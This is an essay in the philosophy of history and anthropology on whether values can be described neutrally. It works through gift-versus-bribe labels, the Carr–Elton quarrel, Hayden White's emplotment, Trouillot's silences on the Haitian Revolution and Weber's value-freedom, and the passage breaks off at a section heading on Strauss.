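# Can Values Be Described Neutrally Across Cultures and Through History?

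## The question and its terms

Historians, anthropologists, translators and survey researchers all have to describe what people value. They report which acts a society honoured, what it found shameful and what its members would make sacrifices for, and they must choose what to include, which words to use and what order to follow. Scholars disagree about whether anyone can make those choices neutrally, or whether describing what people valued always means taking a side in some dispute about how to live.

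A payment to an official shows why it is difficult to describe values neutrally. *Gift Giving and Corruption* (Graycar and Jancsics, 2016) reports that officials in Kazakhstan take money only from people they know, and that the giver hands over the envelope saying "this is for your children". Suppose the official later grants the giver a permit. An economist might record the money as a transfer, the giver would call it a gift, and a prosecutor would call it a bribe, yet all three could have the facts right.

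A describer's own values can enter at four points: what she reports, the words she uses, the story she fits the event into, and how somebody uses the result. What she reports affects how readers judge the event. Most will see corruption if she mentions the permit but omits the remark about the children, and a courtesy if she does the reverse. She might also mention the official's wage. Graycar and Jancsics note that in some countries civil servants earn so little that bribes make up the difference, and a reader who learns this may judge the official more gently, even though the describer has expressed no judgement.

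The choice of words is harder to hide, because calling a payment a gift or a bribe judges it. People see little harm in gifts and condemn bribes almost everywhere. Graycar and Jancsics list twelve payments, from a neighbour's home-baked cakes to the money that an applicant in India offers a driving tester for a licence without a test. They regard only those two as clear, and expect people to argue about the ten in between. For something like this reason, the anthropologist Pickles, in *Transfers*, recommends the word "transfer". He defines it as any movement of economic matter in a single direction, which leaves open what kind of transaction it belongs to. But a neutral word can also omit the difference that matters most to the people involved. Pickles himself complains that earlier scholars, who used "one-way transfers" as the name of a category, ended up with theft and charity in the same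 class.

The same sentence about the envelope could also appear in two different stories, one about the decay of a state and the other about families getting by under a state that never worked. Outsiders often apply the label "corrupt" to the networks of favours that Russians call *blat* and Chinese people call *guanxi*, but Graycar and Jancsics report that anthropologists tend to stress how such networks helped people cope with shortages and bad institutions.

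Rose-Ackerman (1998) writes in *Bribes and gifts*, "One person's bribe is another's gift", and adds that the label changes what people do. Many will refuse to pay what they regard as a bribe even after being told that the payment is efficient and fair. Labels also matter in court. The University of Adelaide's *When is a Gift a Bribe* (2022) describes a case in which a supreme court overturned an official's conviction because nobody had proved an explicit agreement tying a donation or gift to a specific contract, grant or vote. People will dispute a description that can help to put someone in prison, whatever its writer intended.

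### Four claims

Someone who denies that values can be described neutrally may mean any of four things:

- the selection claim, that every account leaves things out;
- the evaluation claim, that every account of values contains value judgements of its own;
- the partisanship claim, that every account of values favours a political side;
- the no-ranking claim, that evidence cannot show one such account to be better than a rival.

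None of these entails the next. Selection, for example, does not entail evaluation. An auditor who copies every tenth entry in a ledger of payments, with the date, the sum and the giver's words, leaves out nine-tenths of the ledger without approving or condemning anything in her copy. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that selection did entail evaluation, at least for historians. In *What is History?*, the British historian E. H. Carr (1961) puts Croce's reasoning as a question: if the historian does not evaluate, "how can he know what is worth recording?" But the auditor can judge a payment worth recording without judging it good or bad. She presumably looks at payments because she cares about something, but her copy does not include that value.

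Evaluation does not entail partisanship either. Calling the neighbour with the cakes kind is a value judgement, but a socialist and a conservative could both accept it, and it would help neither of them in a dispute about how people should live or be governed. Someone could invent a dispute about neighbourly kindness, but the partisanship claim covers every account, so its defenders need to show that such a dispute always exists.

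Carr himself supplies a case in which the no-ranking claim does not follow from partisanship. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister of Germany's Weimar Republic, left 300 boxes of papers when he died in 1929. His secretary, Bernhard, published three volumes of selections, which gave most of their space to Stresemann's successes with the western powers and much less to his dealings with the Soviet Union. In 1945 the British and American governments obtained the boxes and photographed everything, so the selections can now be compared with the full papers. Carr found that Stresemann gave Soviet relations far more constant and anxious attention than a reader of Bernhard would guess. Bernhard's volumes flatter Stresemann and his western policy, and the papers show that they are a poor guide to what he cared about. A defender of the no-ranking claim can still reply that documents can be used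 to correct an emphasis but not to choose between whole stories. That is a better argument, but it does not follow from Bernhard's partiality and needs a separate answer.

Most disputes on this subject arise when someone proves an early claim and then asserts a later one. Carr quotes an unpublished note by the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who observes that St Augustine, Gibbon and Mommsen each saw the past from the standpoint of his own age. Collingwood concludes, "There is no point in asking which was the right point of view." His observation supports the selection claim and perhaps the evaluation claim, but his conclusion is the no-ranking claim, and he gives no argument in the note for that step.

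Carr makes a similar but smaller leap. French historians have called the Paris crowds of the Revolution *les sans-culottes*, *le peuple*, *la canaille* and *les bras-nus*, and each name signals a political affiliation to those who know the rules. Carr infers that, for any historian, "the use of language forbids him to be neutral". But he has shown only that four names were partisan in one quarrel. His own phrase in the same passage, "the Parisian crowds", seems much less partisan.

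### Terms

A value is something that a person or group treats as good, right or worth pursuing, whether or not it is. A neutral description of what people value neither endorses nor condemns those values, and people on opposing sides could accept it as accurate. The word "transfer" may meet the first condition but fail the second, since both the prosecutor and the giver could object that it misses the point.

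An emic description uses the terms of the people it describes, while an etic description uses terms that an outside observer applies to all peoples. In *Emic and etic*, Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) trace the pair to 1950s linguistics; anthropologists took it up in the 1960s, and "etic" came to stand for the ambition to build an objective science of culture. Graycar and Jancsics report that anthropologists treat "gift" and "bribe" as emic terms, so a gift is whatever local people believe a gift to be. Pickles uses "transfer" as an etic term. Neither sort of term is neutral by nature. For example, a Kazakh prosecutor and a Kazakh grandmother are both local people, but they may well disagree about whether an envelope is a gift or a bribe.

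A thick concept, such as "cruel" or "brave", both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a payment a "bribe" is saying that it was made for an official act and that this was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation, and the answer matters a great deal for translation.

Describing a value is different from holding it. An anthropologist can write that a family regards the envelope as a debt of gratitude without thinking that the family owes anything. Carr asks historians for "imaginative understanding" of past minds and avoids the word "sympathy" in case readers take it to imply agreement. Carr also thinks that a historian's own values can make this understanding harder. A nineteenth-century liberal who had learned that killing for one's country was praiseworthy, and killing for one's religion wicked, found it very hard to enter into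 the minds of those who fought the Thirty Years War. His values give us reason to expect bad descriptions from him, but they don't show that he would have had to adopt the fighters' values to write a good one.

Moral relativism, the view that no morality is correct for all people, is also a separate issue. A missionary can be certain that bribery is wrong everywhere and that he can accurately report what his hosts think of it, while a relativist may doubt that he will ever find the right word for what they think. Showing that a description was slanted therefore doesn't support relativism, and refuting relativism wouldn't make any description less slanted.

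### The quarrel among historians

The ideal of telling the past as it was belongs to the nineteenth century. Its best-known statement comes from a preface of 1824, which opens Ranke's *Excerpts from Selected Works*. Leopold von Ranke, a German historian who built his work on letters, diaries and ambassadors' reports, wrote that others had given history the task of judging the past and instructing the present, but that his own book "seeks only to show what actually happened". The historian Richard Evans, in *In Defence of History*, prefers the translation "how it essentially was", since Ranke wanted more than a collection of facts. Ranke was also less naive than his reputation suggests. The same preface says that a historian's purpose depends on his point of view, and then restricts the book to the Latin and Germanic peoples, whose history he calls the heart of all modern history. So he granted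 the selection claim and then made a large value judgement. His refusal to rank past ages also rested on a value judgement, since he held in lectures of 1854 that every epoch is "immediate to God" and has its worth in its own existence. At the end of the century Lord Acton, who planned the first *Cambridge Modern History*, turned the ideal into an instruction to contributors. Their account of Waterloo had to satisfy French, English, German and Dutch readers, and nobody was to be able to tell without the list of authors where one writer had stopped and the next had begun.

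Carr attacked this ideal in lectures at Cambridge in 1961. Millions of people have crossed the Rubicon, he said, but only Caesar's crossing counts as history, because historians decided that it should. In 1850 a mob at Stalybridge Wakes kicked a gingerbread seller to death, and a colleague of Carr's had recently cited the killing in support of an interpretation. Carr thought it would become a fact of history only if other historians accepted that interpretation. He called the belief in a hard core of facts independent of interpretation "a preposterous fallacy". Geoffrey Elton, a Cambridge historian of Tudor England, replied in *The Practice of History* in 1967. Elton held that the past had happened independently of whoever studied it, and that historians could recover the truth about it. Roberts (1998), in a sympathetic account of Elton's thinking, describes the method Elton called "thesis-free",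 in which the historian lets interpretations emerge from the documents instead of going to them for support. Elton answered the argument from selection by saying that picking facts to prove a thesis is bad history, and that readers should test an account against all the known evidence, not only the part its author presents.

Carr and Elton were closer than their quarrel suggests. Carr rejected the no-ranking claim outright, arguing that a mountain looks different from different sides, but it does not follow that it has no shape, or an infinity of shapes. Elton conceded that "In a very real sense history cannot be correctly written", because sentences come one after another and events do not. They still disagreed about whether historians can learn from evidence before bringing any ideas to it, and on this Elton seems to have been wrong. He gave a house as an example of the evidence from which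 a historian should extract the truth. Skinner (2002), in *The practice of history and the cult of the fact*, answers that to call the thing a house is already to interpret it, since some of Sir John Vanbrugh's mausoleums look very like houses and are not. Patrick Collinson makes a related point in the British Academy's *Geoffrey Rudolph Elton* (1997). Elton's Tudor history centres on Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell, and Elton himself admitted that Cromwell may seem to dominate his age because his papers happened to survive.

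In *The future of history* (1997), an essay for the magazine *Prospect*, Evans argues that politics shaped the work of both Carr and Elton. Carr admired the Soviet planned economy and largely left the defeated alternatives to Bolshevism out of his fourteen-volume history of Soviet Russia. Elton, a refugee from central Europe, introduced his main book with the statement that "government must be strong to be worth having". These two eminent cases give the partisanship claim some support, but far too little to justify its "every". Evans does not go on to make the no-ranking claim. He describes a historian who was so sure that German industrialists had backed the Nazis that he missed the word "not" in a letter and quoted one of them as wanting to unite the bourgeois right with the party. A colleague settled what the letter said by checking it.

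Munslow's *What is History?*, a reappraisal of Carr's book of the same title, takes the opposite view. Munslow thinks Carr retreated from the implications of his own argument. If historians supply the significance of events, Munslow argues, then the meaning of the past is not in the evidence, and Carr had no right to claim objectivity. The Stresemann papers are a problem for this as a general argument. It has more force against Carr's particular standard, the historian's sense of the direction in which history is moving. Carr believed that history was moving towards a planned economy of the Soviet kind, so his test of a good history was itself partisan. He was entitled to say that some accounts are better than others, but he did not give readers a fair way to tell which.

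There are now three competing positions on the wider question. The first, which draws on the theorist Hayden White, is that every history of values is political, because events never determine the story a historian makes of them. The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of the second, that a scholar can describe what people value without judging it. The third is that accounts of values do contain their writers' values, but evidence and argument can still show that some accounts are better than others.

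## The case that every history of values is political

Historians can often correct a colleague who has left something out or chosen a loaded word, as Carr corrected Bernhard's picture of Stresemann. Hayden White's argument is harder to answer because it applies even to historians who have made no such mistake. Every historian has to decide where to end her account and what the events amounted to, and White thought the events themselves never settle either choice. Other writers have added arguments about who makes the records, who writes the history of a morality and who translates for whom. Together these arguments make a stronger case than White's alone, although the writers disagree about how far it goes.

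### Endings and plots

In his 1980 essay *The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality*, White compares annals, chronicles and full historical narratives. His annals come from the monastery of Saint Gall, in what is now Switzerland. The annalist listed the years in a column, wrote an event beside some of them and left many blank. He recorded a hard winter and the death of a duke in 709, floods in 712 and great crops in 722. For 732 he noted that Charles fought the Saracens at Poitiers on a Saturday. Later historians presented this battle as the rescue of Christian Europe, but the annalist didn't mention who won, why they fought or whether the battle mattered more than the floods.

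A chronicler comes closer to telling a story. White's example is Richerus of Rheims, who wrote a history of France at the end of the tenth century. His subject is the conflicts of the French, and his account centres on the see of Rheims, where two men each claimed to be the lawful archbishop. He describes events in order and connects each with the next, but he stops without a conclusion, so the reader has to work out what the quarrels amounted to.

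Dino Compagni, a Florentine who had held office in the city, wrote an account of its factional wars around 1310. He ends it by warning the wicked citizens that the Emperor Henry VII is coming to punish them. Henry died in 1313 without taking Florence. Compagni had based his ending on what he thought the factions deserved.

White argues from these cases, roughly, that a narrative needs a last event that shows what the earlier ones were about, but events go on happening and nothing in them marks one as the last. To find that event, the historian must compare how things stood at the beginning and at the end, which requires a standard. White follows Hegel in thinking that a system of law or morality supplies the standard, because people start to tell histories when there is an order that somebody can uphold, break or dispute. A historian who closes a story has therefore judged how that order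 fared and whether it deserved that outcome. White ends the essay by asking, "Could we ever narrativize without moralizing?"

This argument seems too strong when applied to all narratives. An epidemiologist can end the history of an outbreak with the last case, and although she presumably thinks disease is bad, her ending doesn't depend on that view. The argument is much stronger for histories of values. A historian who ends an account of duelling with the last duel can present it as the victory of law over violence, or as the point at which gentlemen stopped caring about honour. Even the neutral-sounding statement that duelling went out of fashion would probably insult a man who had risked his life for his honour, more than either of the other descriptions would.

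White's use of Saint Gall is also open to doubt. *The Greater Annals of St. Gall*, an English translation with an introduction for medievalists, presents the annals as an independent source whose viewpoint often differs from that of others, and as a record of the monks' memory and identity. If this is right, White distinguished too sharply between a list of events and a story. But this doesn't obviously weaken the wider position, since it suggests that even a monk listing events by date had a point of view.

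White had already sorted endings into kinds. White (1973), in *Metahistory*, argues that nineteenth-century historians explained events partly by emplotment, which means turning a series of events into a story of a recognisable type. The historian thereby gives the events a meaning, in the sense of an answer to questions like "What does it all add up to?", as The York Historian's *Hayden White* (2017) explains. White finds four main plots and gives each a master:

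| Plot | How such a story goes | White's example |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | A hero struggles with the world and triumphs over it | Jules Michelet |
| Comedy | Forces in conflict become reconciled, at least for a time | Leopold von Ranke |
| Tragedy | A conflict ends in loss, and the onlookers learn what limits they live under | Alexis de Tocqueville |
| Satire | People stay captive to the world, and hopes of triumph or reconciliation look foolish | Jacob Burckhardt |

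Michelet's hero was the French people, who found their unity in the Revolution. Ranke wrote about European states whose quarrels settled into a balance. White reads Ranke's history as a comedy, even though Ranke wanted to show only what actually happened.

White argues that a historian can fit the same true statements into more than one plot, so the documents don't determine which plot to use. In the preface to *Metahistory*, he concludes that the best grounds for preferring one perspective on history to another "are ultimately aesthetic or moral rather than epistemological". He therefore declines to say whether any of the historians he studies gave a more correct account than another, which is nearly the pure form of the no-ranking claim.

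The partisanship claim also needs a link between plots and politics, and White proposes one. He pairs romance with anarchism, comedy with conservatism and satire with liberalism, as Stroupe sets out in a university handout, *White’s Four Modes of Historical Explanation*. He also pairs tragedy with radicalism. But he calls these pairings affinities and thinks that great historians often work against them. He classes Michelet as a writer of romance but a liberal, and Burckhardt as a satirist but a conservative. So a reader cannot infer a history's politics from its plot. White shows at most that a comprehensive history needs a plot and that its author has moral or aesthetic reasons for choosing one. He also limits the theory to works broader in scope than "the monograph or archival report", which excludes most of what historians now write.

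### Trouillot's four silences

White's historian already has the evidence in front of her. In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) asks how that evidence reached her. He thinks silences enter history at four moments: when somebody makes a source, when somebody assembles an archive, when a historian retrieves facts to make a narrative, and when people decide in retrospect what was significant. He separates these moments for analysis and warns that they overlap in practice. His main case is the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in August 1791, defeated the armies France sent against them, and founded an independent state in January 1804.

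Most slaves could not write, so the written sources for what they wanted came largely from people who owned or managed them. In 1790 a colonist named La Barre assured his wife that the slaves were "tranquil and obedient" and did not even think of revolt. He was badly wrong about other people's values. Trouillot, in *An Unthinkable History*, a chapter of the same book, shows how planters protected such descriptions from the evidence. They explained each escape separately, one by a cruel master and another by poor food, so they never had to conclude that slaves wanted freedom. Even the rebels' officers were first described by their enemies. A French official named Gros, whom the rebels captured in October 1791, spent one night in the camp of a commander called Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci and described him as "a very bad lot".

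Revolutionary France left plenty of records about its colonies, so Trouillot concludes that a lack of sources cannot explain why French historians wrote so little about the colonies. He does think that unequal access to archives still handicaps Haitian researchers. But he uses the phrase "archival power" for something broader, the power to decide what deserves research at all. For example, the *Penguin Dictionary of Modern History*, which covers 1789 to 1945, had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue.

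Historians who did write about the revolution often credited royalists, free people of mixed race or French Jacobins, rather than the slaves themselves, with prompting the revolt. In one of their earliest negotiations with the French, the rebel leaders demanded three days a week to work their own gardens and an end to the whip. These demands are strong evidence of what the rebels valued, but Trouillot says that most historians knew of this evidence and neither used it nor argued against it.

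The last kind of silence concerns significance. Textbooks on the "age of revolutions", from 1776 to 1843, left out the most radical one, in Haiti. France lost more men in Saint-Domingue than at Waterloo, yet French historians almost ignored the colonies in the huge volumes they produced for the bicentenary of their own revolution. Haitians have produced silences too. Henry Christophe, a general who became king, killed Sans Souci during a war among the revolutionaries and later built a palace of the same name. Trouillot reports that local guides correctly tell visitors that the name means "carefree", but few volunteer that the king had killed a man with that name.

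Trouillot's case supports the partisanship claim better than White's plots do, because it doesn't depend on what historians believe. He points out that the Marxist Eric Hobsbawm wrote a book on the age of revolutions in which Haiti scarcely appears, and that the editors of the Penguin dictionary probably had quite different politics from Hobsbawm's. Both helped to preserve a picture of history in which black slaves did not make revolutions. Evidently a historian can, without meaning to, favour one side in a dispute about who may govern themselves.

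The case is also a problem for neutral description as an ideal, because opponents can agree on a false description. In October 1791 Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of the French Society of the Friends of the Blacks, told the National Assembly that reports of the uprising had to be false, partly because slaves could not conceive of a rebellion on their own. Planters and a leading critic of slavery thus agreed about what slaves wanted, but their agreement was worthless as evidence because nobody had asked the slaves. A test that depends on the consent of opponents has to include the people being described, which is impossible for much of the past.

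But Trouillot does not share White's view of evidence. He rejects the idea that a historical narrative is one fiction among others. He says that inventing a massacre and forging archives to support it would produce a fake, and that buildings, bodies and censuses limit what anyone can pass off as history. His complaint about the gardens and the whip also makes little sense unless a history that includes the demands is better than one that omits them. Later work seems to support him. Jeremy Popkin, a historian of the French and Haitian revolutions, reports a new interest in Haiti since Trouillot's protest, and says that the new scholarship complicates some assumptions that Haitians cherish.

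### Moralities with flattering histories

Trouillot described historians who served the powerful by forgetting parts of the past. Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault were interested in moralities whose supporters remember a great deal, but only what reflects well on them. Both wrote what they called genealogies, histories that trace a morality to struggles its supporters would prefer not to mention.

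Nietzsche begins *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) by disputing an earlier history of morality. Some writers had supposed that people first praised unselfish acts because they benefited from them, then forgot the reason and came to regard such acts as good in themselves. Nietzsche objects that this assumes "good" always meant something like "unselfish". He claims that aristocrats first used "good" for themselves and "bad" for common people, without much thought for unselfishness. The people they dominated resented them and reversed the judgement, calling the aristocrats evil and their own meekness good. Someone too weak to take revenge could then describe his restraint as forgiveness. On this account the usual history of morality is neither accurate nor neutral. It hides the fact that one side won a contest over values, and so helps that side.

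Foucault applied the method to punishment. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) opens with the public torture and execution in 1757 of Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed Louis XV, and follows it with a timetable for young prisoners in Paris from about eighty years later. Reformers explained the change as the progress of humanity. Foucault thought they had wanted "not to punish less, but to punish better", with a power that reached more people and regulated more of their lives. The story of progress also made this power hard to criticise, since anyone who objected to the timetable could seem to want public torture back. Historians have since given similarly opposed accounts of the abolition of slavery and the rise of human rights.

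Genealogy strengthens the political reading by explaining how an account of values helps one side, which White's plots do not. But Nietzsche and Foucault each examine a history that somebody had a motive to tell, and their success doesn't show that every history of values works the same way. A discreditable origin also doesn't show that a value is bad, as Nietzsche recognised. Both men still relied on evidence. Nietzsche argued from the history of words, and Foucault opened an essay on Nietzsche by describing genealogy as "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary". Foucault would have had little reason to read the prison reformers' papers if they could not count against the reformers' story of progress.

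### Who describes whom

Ethnographers describe living people, who can in principle object to the description. Two essays in *Writing Culture* (1986), edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, argue that this is a weaker check than it should be.

Clifford's introduction to the volume calls ethnographic truths "inherently partial—committed and incomplete". In another essay he argues that ethnographers write allegories, in which a report about one people also tells a story about something else. He discusses Marjorie Shostak's *Nisa*, the life story of a !Kung woman from the Kalahari. Shostak presents Nisa as evidence about the !Kung, as a woman whose experience of marriage and childbirth might be relevant to women elsewhere, and as one partner in a friendship with an American. Clifford also notices a common plot, in which a way of life is always vanishing just as the ethnographer arrives to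 record it. Readers of such a book will tend to see the people's values as a heritage to preserve, and may miss that those people are arguing about what to change.

In Clifford's phrase, "partial" means both incomplete and committed to a side. He has good evidence that ethnographies are incomplete and that many take a side, but using one word for both makes the first seem to imply the second. The allegories he discusses are better evidence for the evaluation claim, because it is difficult to read *Nisa* as a story about women in general without a view about what matters in a woman's life.

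The anthropologist Talal Asad (1986) makes the more political argument in *The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology*. British anthropologists often described their work as translating cultures, and Asad's essay focuses on one of them, Ernest Gellner. Gellner had complained that his colleagues were too charitable because they kept interpreting strange statements until the statements made sense. He thought some ideas served their social function only because they were confused. For example, the Berbers of Morocco's High Atlas said God chose their saints. Gellner thought the people themselves chose the saints, by treating certain men as saints, and could not admit this without undermining the arrangement.

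Asad objects to the authority that this gives the translator, who claims to find meanings hidden from the speakers themselves. People do follow rules they cannot state, as speakers of a language follow its grammar, but Asad argues that their silence about the rules is not evidence of unconscious meanings. Someone who looks for such meanings, he says, is working more like a psychoanalyst than a linguist. If a Berber says that he honours a saint because God chose him, and the anthropologist reports that he is really maintaining a political arrangement, his denial won't count against her, because her theory already predicts it. BCMCR's *Cultural Translation and academic appropriation*, a summary of the essay by a media research centre in Birmingham, gives a less exotic example, in which anthropologists tended to treat a people's attitudes to its holy days as signs of a wider belief in God or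 gods that they already understood.

Asad argues that the adjustment usually goes one way because languages are unequal. He attributes this to inequality between the societies that speak them. Western countries have had more political and economic power, and much of the knowledge that other people want is in their languages, especially English. The weaker language is therefore more likely to change in translation. An anthropologist who translates the Moroccan word *baraka* as "blessing" loses part of the word's meaning and leaves English unchanged. But when Arabic writers wanted to discuss the European idea of the secular, they coined a new Arabic word. The anthropologist's published description is usually in English, and the people in it may not see it for decades. Asad adds that it may later come back to them as an authority on their own past.

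This argument explains well why errors in describing weaker societies might all lean in the same direction. But it describes a tendency, and a translator who knows about it can resist it. Asad wants her to do so by stretching her own language to fit the other. He therefore thinks some translations of a way of life are better than others and that Gellner's is one of the worse ones.

### The argument in steps

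Put together, the case looks like this. The label after each step shows which of the four claims it reaches.

1. Anyone who describes what people valued leaves most of it out, and the people who made her sources and archives left things out before her. (Selection claim)
2. The evidence does not tell her which remaining facts matter, which words fit them or where the story ends, so she needs some standard of importance. (Selection claim)
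3. When her subject is what people valued, that standard includes a view about which ways of living deserve attention or respect. (Evaluation claim)
4. She takes the standard from a society in which some groups have power over others, and an account that follows it helps one of them in a dispute about how people should live or be governed. (Partisanship claim)
5. Evidence can refute her individual statements, but it cannot show that her story is better than a rival that also contains only true statements. (No-ranking claim)

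White supplies most of steps 2, 3 and 5. Step 4 relies on Trouillot, Foucault and Asad, though Nietzsche could have made the same argument. The claim that every history of values is political needs only the first four steps. Someone who accepts it could still hold, roughly as Trouillot does, that historians should try to replace the false political history with the true one. Step 5 is a separate thesis, and only White clearly holds it among the writers discussed here.

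Step 1 is secure. Steps 2 and 3 are plausible for the large histories that White studied, but less so for a short report of a single demand or custom. Most of the objections concern steps 4 and 5.

### Objections and replies

White often wrote as if any story historians did not find in the events must be one they made up. In "Interpretation, History and Narrative" (1990), the philosopher Noël Carroll replied that choosing which events to include is different from inventing them. A doctor who writes up a case starts with the first symptom and leaves out what the patient had for lunch, but she hasn't invented the infection or the fever it caused. Carroll suspected that White had wanted narratives to be perfect copies of the past and, seeing that none could reproduce all of it, concluded too quickly that they were a kind of fiction. Many historians would agree. Carrard (2019), in *Hayden White,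 Postmodern Anxieties, and the Linguistic Turn*, finds that a large part of the profession still defends the distinction between fact and fiction that White wanted to move past.

White's defenders can accept that causes are real. They can say that he thought historians invent the significance of events, and that a historian cannot work out from causes alone whether the end of duelling was a victory or a loss. This reply seems fair, but it weakens White's position somewhat, because causal evidence does affect which stories historians can tell. If the rebels of Saint-Domingue organised themselves and stated their own demands, a romance in which French Jacobins set them free is hard to defend as a story, even if each sentence in it is true.

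Historians may also not be the only source of plots. Trouillot observes that saying the workers stayed at home is not enough to describe a strike, since they might have agreed to stay at home if it snowed. They are on strike only if they think they are, and a competent account has to include what they think they are doing and why. So the people in an event may already be telling a story about it, as the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues of human lives in general. A historian can get that story right or wrong, even though, as White could point out, participants disagree among themselves and rarely know how things will turn out.

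The word "every" in step 4 is hard to defend. Both a planter and a rebel could accept the sentence "In an early negotiation the rebel leaders asked for three free days a week and an end to the whip" as accurate, the planter because his own side received the demand. A defender of the partisanship claim will probably say that the sentence still helps the rebels, because it embarrasses anyone who thought slaves contented. That may be so, but on this reading any inconvenient truth is partisan. Bernhard's flattering selection from Stresemann's papers and Carr's correction of it would then be political in exactly the same sense, and the claim would be true only in a sense that has nothing to do with bias. It would be better to claim only that most large histories of values are political, for which Trouillot has evidence.

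Critics also say that the position undermines itself. If every account of what people value favours a side and none is better supported than another, the same holds for White's account of what nineteenth-century historians valued, and nobody has a reason to believe it except that it suits them. White anticipates this objection in the preface to *Metahistory*, where he admits that his own book is "cast in an Ironic mode". He says he is consciously turning irony against itself, to show that the ironic attitude is only one of several a historian might take. This is candid, but it doesn't give an opponent who prefers another attitude any reason to change her mind.

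The charge works against step 5 but barely affects step 4. Trouillot can agree that his own book takes a side, since a book can take a side and still be right. He needs readers to accept that the rebels really made those demands and that historians really ignored them, and nothing in steps 1 to 4 stops him from asking for that. Someone who believes step 5 cannot ask for it so easily. She could reply that step 5 is a philosophical claim about histories and not itself a history of values, which would avoid strict contradiction. But White argued for step 5 largely by describing what historians had done, and he presumably wanted readers to think his description was better than Ranke's description of himself.

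### The Holocaust debate

The hardest test of step 5 came in 1990, when the historian Saul Friedlander brought White and his critics together at a conference in Los Angeles. They debated whether White's theory left any reason, apart from moral taste, to reject a history of the Holocaust that a Nazi might write. Friedlander published the papers in 1992 as *Probing the Limits of Representation*.

In a 1982 essay, White called Holocaust denial morally offensive and intellectually bewildering, and treated it as a falsehood about whether an event had taken place. But when he turned to interpretations of the event, he suggested that the truth of the Zionist interpretation lay in its effectiveness in justifying Israeli policies. The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg objected in his paper for the conference that if effectiveness makes an interpretation true, the story told by the denier Robert Faurisson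 would also become true if it ever proved effective. A defender can answer that White had already excluded denial on factual grounds, but this does not help resolve the many disputes in which both sides accept that the killing happened.

White made his concession in his own contribution, "Historical Emplotment and the Problem of Truth". He said that historians would be "eminently justified in appealing to the facts" to dismiss a history that told the story of the Third Reich as a comedy or a pastoral, provided its author presented the plot as a literal account of the events. He exempted ironic works, and praised Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, a comic book that draws Jews as mice and Germans as cats.

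White allowed that facts could exclude a comedy about the Third Reich, but he did not extend this concession to every offensive plot. In 1986 the German historian Andreas Hillgruber published a book that discussed the destruction of the European Jews alongside the collapse of Germany's eastern front, and suggested that historians identify with the German soldiers who were defending civilians there. White thought Hillgruber had broken no rule of respectable history by narrowing the scene, picking his characters and proposing a tragedy about the German army, so he apparently did not think the facts excluded that plot.

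It is hard to see why the line should fall there. Hillgruber's critics pointed out that while the soldiers held the front, the killing could continue behind it. This objection rests on evidence rather than taste, and it counts against telling the defence as a tragedy that leaves out the victims of the camps. It shows that Hillgruber's account hid what the soldiers' defence made possible, even though it doesn't identify a false statement in that account.

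The intellectual historian Martin Jay, another contributor, criticised White from the other direction, arguing that he was so anxious to avoid the charge that anything goes that he had weakened the strongest part of his own theory. Kolchin-Miller (2019), in a student thesis dedicated to White, suggests that a new White arguably emerged in each text he wrote, and perhaps nobody should expect the White of 1992 to agree with the White of 1973. Still, if facts can rule out a comic plot for the Holocaust, they can bear on plots, and White gave no principle that would limit this concession to that one case. A defender of step 5 can still maintain, and may well be right, that the evidence in most disputes about values is compatible with several respectable stories, but she would have to show this for each dispute.

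## The case that values can be described without judging them

Step 3 of the political argument was that a historian's standard of importance includes a view about which ways of living deserve attention or respect. Max Weber, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century, agreed that a scholar's values decide which ways of living she pays attention to, but thought that they need not decide which ones she respects. If he was right, an account of values need not contain a verdict on them, and anyone who wants to prove that every such account is partisan needs a different argument.

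### Weber on attention and approval

In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), Weber defines a value judgement as a practical evaluation of whether something people can influence is satisfactory or unsatisfactory. "Duelling was barbaric" is a value judgement, whereas "Officers despised a man who refused a challenge" only reports one. Weber insists that social scientists can study other people's evaluations as they would any other facts. He asks only that they keep those facts separate from their own opinions about whether the facts are good or bad.

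Weber used the term "value-relevance" for the other way in which values enter research. Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, defends Weber's reasoning. Weber thought that social scientists, unlike physicists, mainly want to understand particular events and institutions rather than find universal laws. They therefore have to choose subjects that matter from some practical point of view, though not necessarily their own. This point of view determines the question but doesn't favour an answer. Hammersley's examples are poverty and social mobility. People with opposed politics want to know how much of each there is, and they draw different conclusions from the same figures. Similarly, a pacifist and a retired officer might both want to know why duelling ended.

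Weber therefore grants the selection claim and denies the evaluation claim. He wrote in 1904, in a passage Hammersley quotes, that "there is no absolutely 'objective' scientific analysis of culture". But critics exasperated him by saying, much as Croce would have, that choosing a subject is already an evaluation. His best answer is probably an example from his discussion of university appointments. A leading jurist had said he would not accept an anarchist as a teacher of law, because anarchists deny that law is valid at all. Weber thought an anarchist could be a good legal scholar and might notice assumptions that everyone else took for granted. Such a scholar would think law important enough to study and could accurately describe what the courts treat as binding without believing that it binds anyone.

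Weber did not think neutrality was easy, and he rejected two popular substitutes for it. Some scholars tried to be objective by taking a position halfway between the parties, but he pointed out that science can't prove the middle position any more than the extreme ones. Others pushed a view on their students while claiming to be "letting the facts speak for themselves", which he called the most abhorrent abuse of all. So he knew that a lecturer can take sides just by choosing which facts to present. He asked lecturers who made value judgements to say so openly.

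Trouillot's evidence about Haiti is a problem for part of this position. Hammersley accepts that a neutral study may help one side. He claims only that the researcher did not design it to do so, and that it is therefore unlikely to favour that side systematically. But historians with quite different politics neglected Haiti, presumably without intending to help any side. If the people who choose research subjects share a blind spot, studies that are each neutral can together favour one side. This is an objection to the selection of subjects more than to any particular study, and Weber could call for more research on Haiti without changing his theory.

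### Strauss and the word "cruelty"

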